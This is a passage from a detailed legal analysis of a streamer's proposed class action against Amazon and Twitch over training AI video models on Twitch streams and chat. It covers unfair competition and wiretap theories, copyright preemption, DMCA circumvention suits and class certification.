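At the rates Bloomberg reported, the 1,000 hours that Pandiscia says he has streamed would be worth $60,000 to $240,000, but few buyers would pay him that much. The creators in Bloomberg's report were selling unpublished footage, which is scarcer than a public broadcast. Buyers also choose which footage they want, and many hours of one person playing the same game add little to a dataset. A streamer usually can't license the game's artwork or music, so a buyer might need the publisher's permission as well.

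The rates are also implausible when applied to all of Twitch. If 3.2 million creators each streamed for one hour a month, they would produce 38.4 million hours a year. At $60 an hour, that footage would cost $2.3 billion, more than twice what Amazon paid for the company in 2014. A buyer would take a small sample or negotiate a much lower price for the archive.

Amazon's licensing contracts would be better evidence than any of these figures. Amazon says it trained Nova Reel partly on licensed data, so it may have records of what it paid for video to train the same model that Pandiscia suspects was trained on Twitch content. Those prices would still need adjusting for quality and rights, but they would show what Amazon was willing to pay for permission.

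## Unfair competition and the claim that streams were intercepted

Pandiscia's fourth count, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), includes the claim that Amazon in effect wiretapped Twitch's streams and chat. The UCL bars "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a plaintiff has to prove only one of the three.

### Three ways to break the UCL

A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks some other law. Lawyers say the UCL "borrows" the other law, and it can do so even when that law gives private people no right to sue. For example, if a shop breaks a labelling rule that only officials can enforce, a customer who lost money can often sue under the UCL.

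A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law, and California courts have not settled on a test for unfairness in consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm to consumers against the company's reasons, some look for a conflict with the policy of a specific law, and some ask whether consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Creators could not have avoided training in 2024 that nobody had told them about. Pandiscia will find it harder to show a substantial injury, because he still has his videos and his audience.

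A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Pandiscia mainly objects that Twitch's privacy notice listed many uses of personal information but did not list AI training until 12 August 2026.

### The laws Pandiscia borrows

According to PPC Land, Pandiscia cites section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), contractual rights, and Article I, section 1 of the California Constitution to argue that the training was unlawful.

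The contractual rights add little to the unfair competition claim, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Shroyer v. New Cingular Wireless* (2010) that a breach of contract violates California's Unfair Competition Law only if the conduct is also unlawful, unfair or fraudulent for some other reason.

California's constitution lists privacy among people's inalienable rights, and in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) the state Supreme Court held that this right also binds private organisations. A plaintiff must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of it. Courts sometimes base a reasonable expectation on what a company has told its users, so Pandiscia can point to the old privacy notice. But he was building LEGO in front of an open audience of strangers, which is difficult to call private. Section 631 is therefore the main law left for him to borrow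 in his unfair competition claim.

### Lost money, reliance and remedies

Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the UCL has had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Pandiscia can point to what he spent on equipment, props and subscriptions. The equipment money presumably went to other companies, and he would have needed a camera whether or not Amazon trained on his streams. The subscriptions are a better example of such a loss because Twitch keeps part of what people pay for them. He could say he would not have bought them if he had known about the training.

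He could also argue that the recordings themselves are property that Amazon took without paying. Judges in the Northern District of California disagree about whether this argument works for personal data. A stream has a clearer owner than a browsing history, but Amazon's copying did not deprive him of his recordings.

For claims based on deception, the named plaintiff must also have relied on what the company said or left out. For example, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by three players who said deceptive advertising had led them to spend thousands of dollars on mobile games. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Class Suit Against Mobile Gaming Platform Citing Lack Of Reliance* (2026) reports that they had not alleged that they relied on the advertising. When a company has stayed silent, the plaintiff must show that he would have noticed a disclosure and acted differently, and Pandiscia's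 decision to opt out helps him show this.

Federal courts also require plaintiffs to plead fraud in detail. In *Paul de Ayora v. Inspire Brands, Inc.*, decided in the Northern District of California in December 2025, people sued several restaurant chains because their websites allegedly tracked visitors who had declined cookies. The judge found that every claim depended on deception and dismissed them all, with permission to amend, partly because the plaintiffs had not said when in a four-year period they visited the sites. He distinguished an earlier case in which people had challenged the data collection itself without accusing anyone of lying. Pandiscia would therefore benefit from keeping the interception argument separate from his claim that Twitch misled creators.

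Even if he wins on this count, he cannot recover damages under the UCL, which allows injunctions and restitution. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court limited restitution to money or property in which the plaintiff has an ownership interest. He therefore could not use this count to collect Amazon's profits from Nova Reel. A licence fee that Amazon never paid is also hard to describe as money it took from him.

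All of these remedies are equitable, so the *Sonner* rule that threatens Pandiscia's unjust enrichment claim also applies here, and he must show that damages would be inadequate. An injunction is easier to justify than restitution, because paying for past training would not prevent more of it. But Pandiscia has opted out, so he must also show that Amazon is still likely to use his channel. Reports that the switch turns itself back on could help him. If the court dismissed the UCL claim only because damages were adequate, he could probably refile it in state court, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Guzman v. Polaris* (2022) that such a dismissal does not decide the merits.

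### How streams and chat reach viewers

The interception argument starts with the route a live stream takes. The streamer's software sends the video to Twitch using a standard protocol, RTMP. While the broadcast continues, Twitch converts the video into several quality levels and distributes it to servers closer to the audience. Each viewer's player downloads it in short pieces, usually a few seconds behind the streamer. Chat is faster, and Twitch normally delivers messages to everyone connected to the channel within about a second.

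PPC Land reports that Pandiscia's lawyers conclude from this that live broadcasts and chat are acquired while still on their way to viewers, and that Amazon, as a separate company, is not a party to conversations between streamers and viewers. Their technical sources are Twitch's engineering and developer documents, which explain how Twitch receives the material. The lawyers still need facts showing that Amazon's AI teams received it at the same moment.

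### What section 631 forbids

California passed CIPA in 1967 with telephones in mind. Section 631(a) makes it illegal to:

- tap a telephone or telegraph line;
- read, or try to learn, the contents of a communication while it is in transit, willfully and without the consent of all parties;
- use information obtained in either of those ways;
- help someone else do any of these things.

The ban on tapping lines is of little use to Pandiscia because judges generally hold that it does not apply to the internet. He needs to show instead that Amazon read streams or chat in transit. If Amazon did, training on them could count as using the information, and Twitch could be liable for helping Amazon.

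Some judges doubt that section 631 should apply to websites. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), Judge Jay Bybee of the Ninth Circuit wrote separately about the many lawsuits that apply it that way. According to the National Law Review's *No Wire, No Violation*, he pointed out that the decision plaintiffs often cite to support these suits is not binding because it was unpublished, and that it dealt only with the ban on reading communications in transit.

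### Reading in transit or copying from storage

In *R.C. v. Sussex Publishers, LLC* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California explained that a communication is in transit until it reaches its intended recipient. Visitors to the *Psychology Today* website accused its publisher of helping Google read their searches for therapists. The judge twice dismissed this claim because the plaintiffs had described Google reading the data after receiving it. Their next attempt succeeded with a detailed account of the software and a video that showed Google's code capturing a choice such as "Anxiety" at the moment the user clicked on it.

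Pandiscia's lawyers will need similar detail about Amazon. The *de Ayora* plaintiffs asserted that outside companies acquired their communications in transit, but the judge rejected this because the plaintiffs had not explained how the software worked.

Plaintiffs who get past this stage often lose once both sides have produced evidence. In *Torres v. Prudential*, a judge found that an outside company had not accessed what people typed into a web form while it was in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). Reading a message requires some effort to understand it, and the software had stored the entries without interpreting them. In *Gutierrez*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a customer who had used Converse's website chat, because she had no evidence that the company supplying the chat software read her messages in real time (Maatman, Donoho and Garippo, *Ninth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment For Defendant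 On CIPA Claim*).

*Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025) is another warning. A woman sued an eating-disorder clinic whose website sent Meta the addresses of the pages she visited, the time she spent on them and some of the buttons she clicked. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the clinic because Meta had not read this information in transit. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Narrows CIPA In Transit Liability* (2025) reports that he worried a broader interpretation would make redundant much of section 632, CIPA's separate ban on recording confidential conversations. He urged the legislature to rewrite all of CIPA from scratch.

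These rulings are a serious problem for Pandiscia because developers normally train models on stored files. The clipping and captioning in Amazon's VidLA paper are much easier to do with a finished recording. If Amazon copied past streams from Twitch's archive, it did not intercept them. Saving a live stream for later use may not support the claim either, because *Torres* suggests that storing data without interpreting it is not reading.

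The plaintiff's best chance of showing interception is to point to a feature that runs during the broadcast. Twitch transcribes nearly all its audio, and AutoMod can check a chat message before other viewers see it. His argument would be much stronger if an Amazon system did this work live and Amazon could keep the results for its own models. There is no public evidence that this happened, and Twitch says AutoMod and captions do not retain material to train generative models.

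### Whether Amazon is an outsider

A participant in a conversation cannot illegally eavesdrop on it. Twitch has a good claim to be a participant, or at least a necessary recipient, because streamers deliberately send their video to its servers. *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (Inside Class Actions, October 2025) describes a suit against Gen Digital, which owns a browser extension that checks websites for safety. The plaintiffs lost because they had not alleged that the company was an outsider and had accepted that it might need to take part.

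Pandiscia therefore focuses on Amazon. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to secretly listen in on her telephone call with her former husband. The California Supreme Court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an unannounced listener hear it live. By the same reasoning, Twitch could give Amazon an old recording without any interception, but a secret live feed might break the law.

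Judges in California have used two main tests to decide whether a software company counts as an outsider to a conversation. Some treat the company as an extension of its client, like a tape recorder, if it only processes conversations for that client. Others treat it as an outsider if it is capable of using the conversations for its own purposes.

Courts have increasingly accepted the second test in cases about AI. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the Northern District of California, a woman called Domino's to order a pizza and gave her address and card number to an AI assistant run by ConverseNow, thinking she was speaking to the restaurant. The judge let her claims proceed because ConverseNow used calls to improve its own products. The judge relied partly on *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), which involved Amazon's call-centre software. Amazon's terms allowed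 it to use callers' conversations to improve its own AI and that of its affiliates, which was enough for the case to continue.

*Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports a similar result in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a November 2025 case about software that analyses customers' calls. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee applied much the same reasoning to Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) says Otter described itself as a service provider acting for the people in the meeting. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the judge allowed the wiretapping claims to proceed because Otter had allegedly kept conversations and used them for its own purposes, including machine learning.

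On this reasoning, Amazon looks like an outsider if it received live streams to train models that it sold to other customers. Pandiscia should rely on that use more than on Amazon being a separate company, which the *Taylor* judge found a less helpful test. But all these rulings came before the plaintiffs had to prove anything, and they concerned vendors, not parent companies.

Amazon's ownership of Twitch causes difficulties for both sides. The *de Ayora* judge dismissed the restaurants' parent company because the plaintiffs had not connected it to the tracking, so Pandiscia must describe what Amazon itself did. Amazon could argue that it was a party all along because the definition of "Twitch" included Twitch's affiliates. Pandiscia calls Amazon an outsider here but also sues it for breaking a contract with streamers. He can plead both, but at trial he would have to reconcile them.

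### Public streams, subscriber chat and private messages

Anyone can watch an ordinary Twitch stream, including Amazon's employees. Amazon can argue that it is an intended recipient of a broadcast addressed to everyone. Pandiscia could answer that streamers invite people to watch, not to train models. But that objection concerns how Amazon used the stream, and section 631 first requires an interception.

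The statute's wording helps him somewhat. Section 632 protects only "confidential" communications, while section 631 covers any message, report or communication. The federal Wiretap Act expressly exempts electronic communications that are readily accessible to the general public, but section 631 has no such exemption. Read literally, section 631 could therefore cover a public stream. Courts may well resist that reading, since CIPA's purpose is to stop people from listening secretly.

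A subscriber-only chat is only slightly more private, because the setting limits who can post but usually not who can read the messages. A stream that only subscribers can watch is more private because the streamer has restricted the audience, but anyone willing to pay can generally join, and a popular channel may have thousands of subscribers.

Private messages, which Twitch calls "whispers", would support a much stronger claim, because the sender chooses the recipient and has no reason to expect Amazon to read the message. But Twitch's list of channel content covers stream chat and does not mention whispers, and there is no public evidence that Amazon trained on them.

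The successful AI cases mostly involve conversations more private than a stream. Taylor gave her card number over the telephone, and Otter's software recorded online meetings. Even in the Otter case, several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The interception claims survived that ruling, but it would be a concern for a streamer who also relies on the constitutional right to privacy.

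### Whether everyone agreed

Section 631 requires the consent of all parties, while federal law and most states require only one participant's. Insider Gaming's *Amazon, Twitch Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Generative AI Training* quotes Pandiscia's allegation that the companies' systems are "incapable of obtaining" everyone's consent, because the channel owner's setting applies to everyone in the chat.

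Twitch's best answer is that everyone who chats has an account and accepted its terms, which include a content licence covering chat messages. That probably shows consent to Twitch displaying and storing the messages, but it is weaker evidence of consent to Amazon reading them live for its own purposes. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a company relying on consent must show that a reasonable user would have understood from its disclosures what they were agreeing to. Twitch did not mention AI training in its terms or privacy notice before August 2026.

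Pandiscia's section 631 claim is therefore strongest on consent, at least for chat before that date. But his argument could also make common moderation tools illegal. Many streamers use independent bots that read every message in real time, and nobody asks each viewer to approve them. To avoid that result, a judge could find that people who post in a public chat accept that outside software will read it.

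### Why there is no separate wiretap count

Under section 637.2 of the Penal Code, people can sue directly for a violation of section 631. They can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, without having to show that they lost anything. Pandiscia uses section 631 only within the UCL count, so he gives up the $5,000 awards and must show that he lost money or property, as the UCL requires. He must still prove that the interception happened.

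One violation for each of the 3.2 million creators in the complaint's lower monthly estimate would put $16 billion at stake. The plaintiff's lawyers have not publicly explained why they did not bring a direct claim, but the lack of evidence about live access is a likely reason. A direct claim would also have drawn attention to the weakest part of their case.

Timing may also have mattered, because people have one year to sue under CIPA but four years under the UCL. Pandiscia alleges that the training began by 2024. His lawyers argue that the time limit should not start until creators could have discovered the training. Amazon could reply that Minton talked about it publicly in 2024, although few streamers are likely to have heard him.

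Pandiscia can ask to add a direct claim later, particularly if discovery shows that Amazon had a live feed. Farley and Saladrigas describe *Thele v. Google*, in which users have already brought a direct claim under CIPA over default settings. The users say that Google turned on Gemini features that analysed their emails, chats and meetings. *Khan v. Figma* is closer to Pandiscia's case. Customers of the design-software company object that it enrolled them in AI training by default, and like him they rely mainly on contract and related privacy arguments.

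## Whether copyright law blocks the claims

Pandiscia does not claim that anyone infringed his copyright, but copyright law could still defeat much of his case. Under copyright preemption, federal law displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, and the defendants will almost certainly argue that his do. That argument is strongest against the unjust enrichment count and weakest against the express contract count.

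### Why the complaint has no copyright count

A streamer who records an original video automatically owns the copyright in it. But the owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement, and in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) the US Supreme Court held that the owner must wait until the Copyright Office has decided on the application. Foreign works are exempt, so some streamers outside the United States could sue without registering.

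Most streamers never register their copyrights. Someone who streams four times a week would have about 200 videos a year to register, and few of those videos would earn enough to justify the fee.

Pandiscia could register his old streams now, but section 412 of the Copyright Act limits what late registrants can recover. An owner who registers before the infringement begins, or within three months of publication, can ask for statutory damages, usually $750 to $30,000 per work, without proving a loss. The court can also order the infringer to pay the owner's legal fees. A late registrant gets neither and must prove an actual loss or the infringer's profits from the work. For the owner of a channel with 900 followers, such a suit would probably cost more than it could recover.

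Registration also limits who can benefit from a class action. Law360 notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, settled with a group of authors for $1.5 billion. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each, and one of the conditions was timely registration. Almost no Twitch streamers would qualify for a class with the same condition.

### Fair use

Amazon could also answer a copyright claim by arguing fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other things.

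US courts have not settled whether AI training is fair use, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its storage of 7 million pirated copies was not, as Kumaresan reports in *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Wins Fair Use Ruling, But Faces Trial Over Book Piracy*. Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that training could often be unlawful if a model's output flooded the market for the originals. A Delaware judge had already rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Ross appealed that ruling.

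Amazon would have a fairly good fair use argument. It could get the recordings from its own subsidiary, Twitch, without using a pirate site, and six-second clips from Nova Reel seem unlikely to replace a live stream.

Contract claims avoid this defence because a company can promise not to do something that copyright law would otherwise allow. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) makes the same point about the fair use arguments that helped AI companies in the book cases. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, said Reddit avoided a pure copyright fight with Anthropic because "those claims are harder to prove", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

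### The two-part test

Section 301 of the Copyright Act blocks a state claim only if both of these are true:

- The material is of a kind that copyright covers.
- The right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the rights to copy, adapt, distribute or display a work.

To avoid being equivalent to a copyright claim, a claim needs an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. Suppose a shop photocopies a rival's catalogue. Copyright law blocks a claim that the copying was unfair, but if the shop lied to get the catalogue, the rival can sue over the lie.

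Streams easily meet the first condition, because the Act expressly covers audiovisual works. They meet it even if they aren't registered. Many chat messages are too short for copyright to protect, but that probably doesn't help Pandiscia, because the Ninth Circuit said in *Montz v. Pilgrim Films* (2011) that section 301 can apply even to ideas, which copyright never protects.

Copyright law may not block claims over streams that nobody recorded with the streamer's permission, because federal copyright covers only recorded or otherwise "fixed" works. A streamer who had turned off saved broadcasts could try this argument. Twitch would answer that its content licence gave it permission to copy the stream.

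Copyright law may also block a claim about a streamer's voice. In *Laws v. Sony* (2006), the singer Debra Laws sued after Sony used a sample of her recording in a Jennifer Lopez song. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law blocked her claim for misuse of her voice because Sony had used her voice only as part of a copyrighted recording.

A plaintiff can therefore lose a state claim without having a usable copyright claim to replace it. In *Kodadek v. MTV Networks* (1998), a man claimed that the creator of *Beavis and Butt-Head* had copied his drawings. The Ninth Circuit rejected his copyright claim because his registration was invalid, and held that copyright law blocked his claim under California's unfair competition statute.

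### What the courts decided in Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied Reddit posts to train Claude. Reddit brought five claims under California law and none for copyright infringement. Three of the claims (breach of contract, unjust enrichment and unfair competition) resemble Pandiscia's. The other two were trespass to chattels (interference with Reddit's servers) and interference with Reddit's contracts with its users.

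Two courts have ruled on whether copyright law blocks these claims, and some coverage confuses their rulings. Reddit filed its case against Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. Anthropic moved it to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright case, but the federal judge, Trina Thompson, sent it back in March 2026.

Thompson found an extra element in all five claims. For unjust enrichment, she pointed to allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance with Reddit's rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). For unfair competition, the extra elements included deception. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that Anthropic had publicly said it obeyed robots.txt, a file that sets out which parts of a website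 bots may visit, but allegedly ignored Reddit's.

The ruling in Reddit's case against Anthropic helps Pandiscia less than it appears to, because the judge was deciding only which court should hear the case. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) asked her court to return it to San Francisco Superior Court. Anthropic had to prove that the case belonged in federal court, and any doubt counted against the company. Pandiscia's case is already in federal court because of the size of his proposed class, so the defendants would use preemption to end his claims rather than to change courts.

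Back in state court, Anthropic filed a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court heard the arguments on 12 August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Berg (2026), in *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*, correctly attributes the September 2026 decision to "a San Francisco judge". National Law Review (2026) attributes it to a federal judge, which must be a mistake, since federal courts do not use demurrers and Thompson no longer had the case.

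The state court let the contract, interference and unfair competition claims continue because each required more than unauthorised copying and involved state interests outside copyright law. Privacy may have been important, since Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, wrote that the judge seemed receptive at the hearing to Reddit's argument that Anthropic had violated rules protecting users' data. The court rejected the unjust enrichment and trespass claims as written, but Reddit may amend them. Preemption was probably at least part of the reason, because Berg reports that the judge found extra elements in most, not all, of Reddit's allegations.

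A federal judge does not have to follow a state trial court on this question, and Reddit has stronger facts than Pandiscia. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site 100,000 times and kept visiting after it told the company to stop. Pandiscia cannot allege anything similar because Twitch, Amazon's subsidiary, already had the streams. He can point to Twitch's privacy promises, which resemble the user protections that Reddit relies on.

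Reddit also doesn't own most of the posts on its site, whereas Pandiscia owns the copyright in at least part of his videos. A judge may more easily conclude that a complaint about copying is really about copyright when it comes from the copyright owner.

### X Corp. v. Bright Data

Judge Alsup, who later decided the Anthropic book case, took a broader view of preemption in a dispute between X, formerly Twitter, and Bright Data, which collects and sells public web data. X's terms forbade users to scrape posts. In May 2024 Alsup dismissed X's claims, holding that copyright law blocked the ones about scraping and selling data.

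The judge in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. This test, called conflict preemption, replaced the usual search for an extra element. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* points out that it let him avoid many Ninth Circuit cases in which defendants had failed to defeat contract claims under section 301.

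The judge summarised his reasons in a later order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Alsup, 2024). X had declined to take ownership of its users' posts, which spared it some legal burdens, but then used its terms to stop others from copying them. This interfered with the users' right to decide who could copy their work, other people's right to make fair use of it, and the public's freedom to use facts.

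Much of this reasoning does not apply to Pandiscia. He is one of the users whose rights Alsup wanted to protect, and he is trying to control only his own work. Amazon could still argue that he wants to use a contract to prevent fair use. But X's terms restricted a large part of the public, while Pandiscia wants to hold Twitch and its owner to terms Twitch wrote.

In November 2024 Alsup let X sue over how Bright Data had accessed X's servers, but again refused to allow the scraping claims. He also noted that his earlier ruling had left room for claims that protect privacy. The companies reached a settlement in principle in June 2025 (Eslinger, 2025, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*). Bright Data's chief executive said the terms were confidential and the company would keep offering its services (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Settles Data Scraping Dispute Against Israeli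 Data Firm*). Because the companies settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's approach, and other judges in the district are free to reject it.

### Unjust enrichment in other AI cases

On 31 July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled on Reddit's suit against SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping Google search results, and Perplexity, an AI company that allegedly used it. The date and court come from Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The judge held that copyright law blocked Reddit's New York claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because both were essentially about copying. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that bypassing Google's anti-bot system did not count as an extra element for these claims. Four months earlier, Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about similar allegations.

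David Millette, a YouTube creator, also pleaded unjust enrichment and unfair competition when he sued OpenAI and then Nvidia in August 2024 over the use of YouTube videos for AI training. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling that such claims can survive preemption. The YouTubers who sued Amazon in April 2026 did not plead unjust enrichment.

### How the four counts compare

**Express contract.** The Ninth Circuit has generally let people enforce contracts that limit how someone uses a work. In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), customers had agreed to use Altera's software only to program Altera's own chips, and a competitor encouraged them to break that promise. The court held that copyright law did not block Altera's claim, because the promise concerned use and not just copying. Pandiscia can argue that the purpose clause also concerns use and not just copying. Twitch's privacy promises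 are even further from copyright, since they concern notice and consent.

The main danger is that if the purpose clause only limits Twitch's permission and contains no promise, this part of the count looks like a copyright claim under *MDY Industries v. Blizzard*. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) notes that federal appeals courts also disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as an extra element. In 2022 the Second Circuit ruled against the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying lyrics in breach of its terms. But the Ninth Circuit's decisions govern Pandiscia's case.

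**Implied contract.** Copyright law may block this claim. Pandiscia alleges that Twitch made an implied promise not to copy streams at scale for undisclosed commercial purposes. That is much closer to *Del Madera v. Rhodes and Gardner* (1987), in which the court treated an implied promise not to copy a developer's map as equivalent to copyright, than to *Grosso v. Miramax* (2004). In *Grosso*, a writer said the makers of the poker film *Rounders* had used his script without paying him. The Ninth Circuit let him sue on an implied promise to pay for his ideas, because copyright law gives no right to payment for ideas. Pandiscia's related claim for breach of good faith is somewhat safer because it depends on the written contract.

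The unjust enrichment claim is the hardest to distinguish from a copyright claim because it does not require a promise. In *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024), website owners sued because Google's phone app displayed advertisements over their pages. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law blocked their unjust enrichment claim. Unlike the rulings for Reddit, that decision binds the judge in Pandiscia's case. Rijo notes that Thompson cited *Best Carpet* when deciding that copyright covers Reddit's content.

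Pandiscia's best answer is that the companies obtained the streams by hiding how they would use them. A judge may reply that copying without telling the owner is just copying without permission. Losing this count would hurt him most against Amazon, which may not be a party to Twitch's contract.

**Unfair competition.** Whether copyright law blocks this claim depends on what Pandiscia says was wrong. Copyright law should not block theories based on secretly reading messages in transit or deceiving people about how a company will use their information, because those acts are different from copying a work. It probably does block the argument that taking videos for training without payment was unfair, as *Kodadek* suggests. The interception theory is among the safest from preemption, but very little evidence supports it.

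His lawyers have made the defence easier by using language that sounds like a copyright claim. FindLaw summarises their complaint as alleging that the companies benefited from "infringing on" creators' videos, and PC Gamer quotes them as saying that the companies should have negotiated "for lawful licenses". The judge will look at the substance of each count, but an amended complaint could put more emphasis on broken promises and concealment.

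### The suits over digital locks

Some of the wording in Pandiscia's complaint seems to come from the YouTubers' suit against Amazon. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Ted Entertainment, 2026) concedes that most YouTube videos are unregistered but says this "does not render them valueless or leave them unprotected". The Next Web quotes the same words from Pandiscia's complaint. But the YouTubers are suing under a federal law that does not require registration.

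The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A successful plaintiff can receive $200 to $2,500 for each violation without proving a loss. Fair use is less likely to help the defendant, because the violation is bypassing the measure, regardless of how the defendant later uses the work.

The plaintiffs are Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, and two golf channels. They allege that Amazon used automated download programs and constantly changing IP addresses to collect videos for Nova Reel. YouTube lets people watch a video but hides the file's address with a "rolling cipher", a code that its player can solve. It also limits rapid downloads and sometimes asks users to prove they are human.

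The YouTubers can identify particular videos, which Pandiscia cannot yet do. For example, they say that 146 h3h3 Productions videos appear in HD-VILA-100M, one of several published datasets they accuse Amazon of using. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling in their case by early December.

In a similar case that has gone further, a federal judge in California refused on 2 October to dismiss YouTubers' claims against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, over its text-to-video products. The judge found it plausible that the company had harmed the creators and bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections (Atkins, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, 2026). The ruling makes an early win for Amazon in Seattle less likely, though it does not bind the court there.

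Apple, which the same three plaintiffs are suing, has the best objection to their theory. In its motion to dismiss, Apple (2026) says that a locked black box controls access to a painting, while a glass case lets everyone see the painting and prevents only certain uses, such as photocopying. Apple argues that YouTube videos are like the painting in the glass case because anyone can watch them, and that the part of the DMCA the plaintiffs cite covers only locks on access, like the black box.

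The judge in the SerpApi case rejected a similar argument about Google's anti-bot system, comparing the system to a door that opens only when it recognises a resident's face. Eleven days earlier, a judge in California had dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi over the same system. Moreno (2026) explains in *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* that Google had not plausibly alleged that it ran the system with the copyright owners' authority.

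None of this fits Twitch well. Pandiscia's own lawyers point out that Twitch controls any technical barrier that keeps outsiders from the files, so nobody had to bypass one if Twitch gave Amazon copies.

The plaintiffs could argue that Twitch unlocked the videos without permission from the streamers, who own the copyrights. But a DMCA circumvention claim requires that someone avoided, removed or otherwise defeated a technical protection, and a company that opens its own storage in the normal way has not done that. The theory would apply only if Amazon's AI teams had scraped Twitch's public website as an outsider would, which Pandiscia does not allege. An outsider who bypasses a video site's protections can therefore face a federal claim that doesn't apply to a company with authorized access to the same videos in its own storage.

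### Who owns what a stream shows

A streamer often owns only part of a broadcast. The game's publisher generally owns the characters, artwork and story, and musicians or their record companies own any background songs. The streamer owns what they add, such as commentary, camera footage of themselves and the screen design. Many publishers let people stream their games and earn advertising income, but that permission doesn't give streamers the right to license the game to an AI company.

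If Pandiscia registered a gaming stream and sued for infringement, his claim would cover only his own contribution. A claim over his LEGO videos would be simpler because he films them himself, although the LEGO company may own the rights to some of the figures and designs in them.

Shared ownership is less of a problem for the plaintiff's contract claims. Twitch's licence covers the content a user streams, and any promise to limit the use of that content would apply even if the stream contained someone else's game. Shared ownership matters more when he calculates his losses, because Amazon can argue that much of the training value came from the game.

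Game publishers and record companies may have stronger copyright claims against Amazon than the streamers do. They are more likely to have registered their works, and a streamer cannot give Twitch rights that belong to someone else. Even if Twitch's terms allowed training on the streamers' own material, Amazon would still need permission from the owners or a fair use defense to train on the games and music in the same recordings.

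## The class, the money and the request to delete models

Twitch's terms cap its liability to any one user at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater, so a suit for Pandiscia alone would hardly be worth bringing. Substantial money is at stake only if a judge lets him represent other creators.

### The proposed class

According to The Next Web, the complaint defines the class as all content creators who used Twitch "and whose content was used to train Amazon's AI products without consent". The definition has no start date and covers creators worldwide. PPC Land adds that it excludes judges, the two companies and their affiliates, and the lawyers on both sides.

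Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can certify a class only if it has too many members to sue one by one, the members share at least one legal or factual question, the plaintiff's claims are typical of theirs, and he and his lawyers will represent them properly. If the class wants damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than separate suits. Pandiscia will need evidence for all of this, because the court assumes his allegations are true only when it decides the motion to dismiss.

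The class should be large enough, because even a prototype could have used thousands of channels. Twitch's standard terms also help the plaintiff. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court required class members to share a question whose answer resolves an issue central to all their claims at once. The meaning of the purpose clause is a good example, because Twitch gave nearly everyone the same sentence and let almost nobody negotiate it.

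The class definition should be revised because the words "without consent" make membership depend on the main issue in the case. If a jury found that creators had consented, they would never have been in the class, so the verdict would not bind them and they could sue again. Lawyers call this a fail-safe class, and the Ninth Circuit disapproved of such definitions in *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022). Judges often let plaintiffs fix the problem by replacing the disputed words with dates or other neutral facts.

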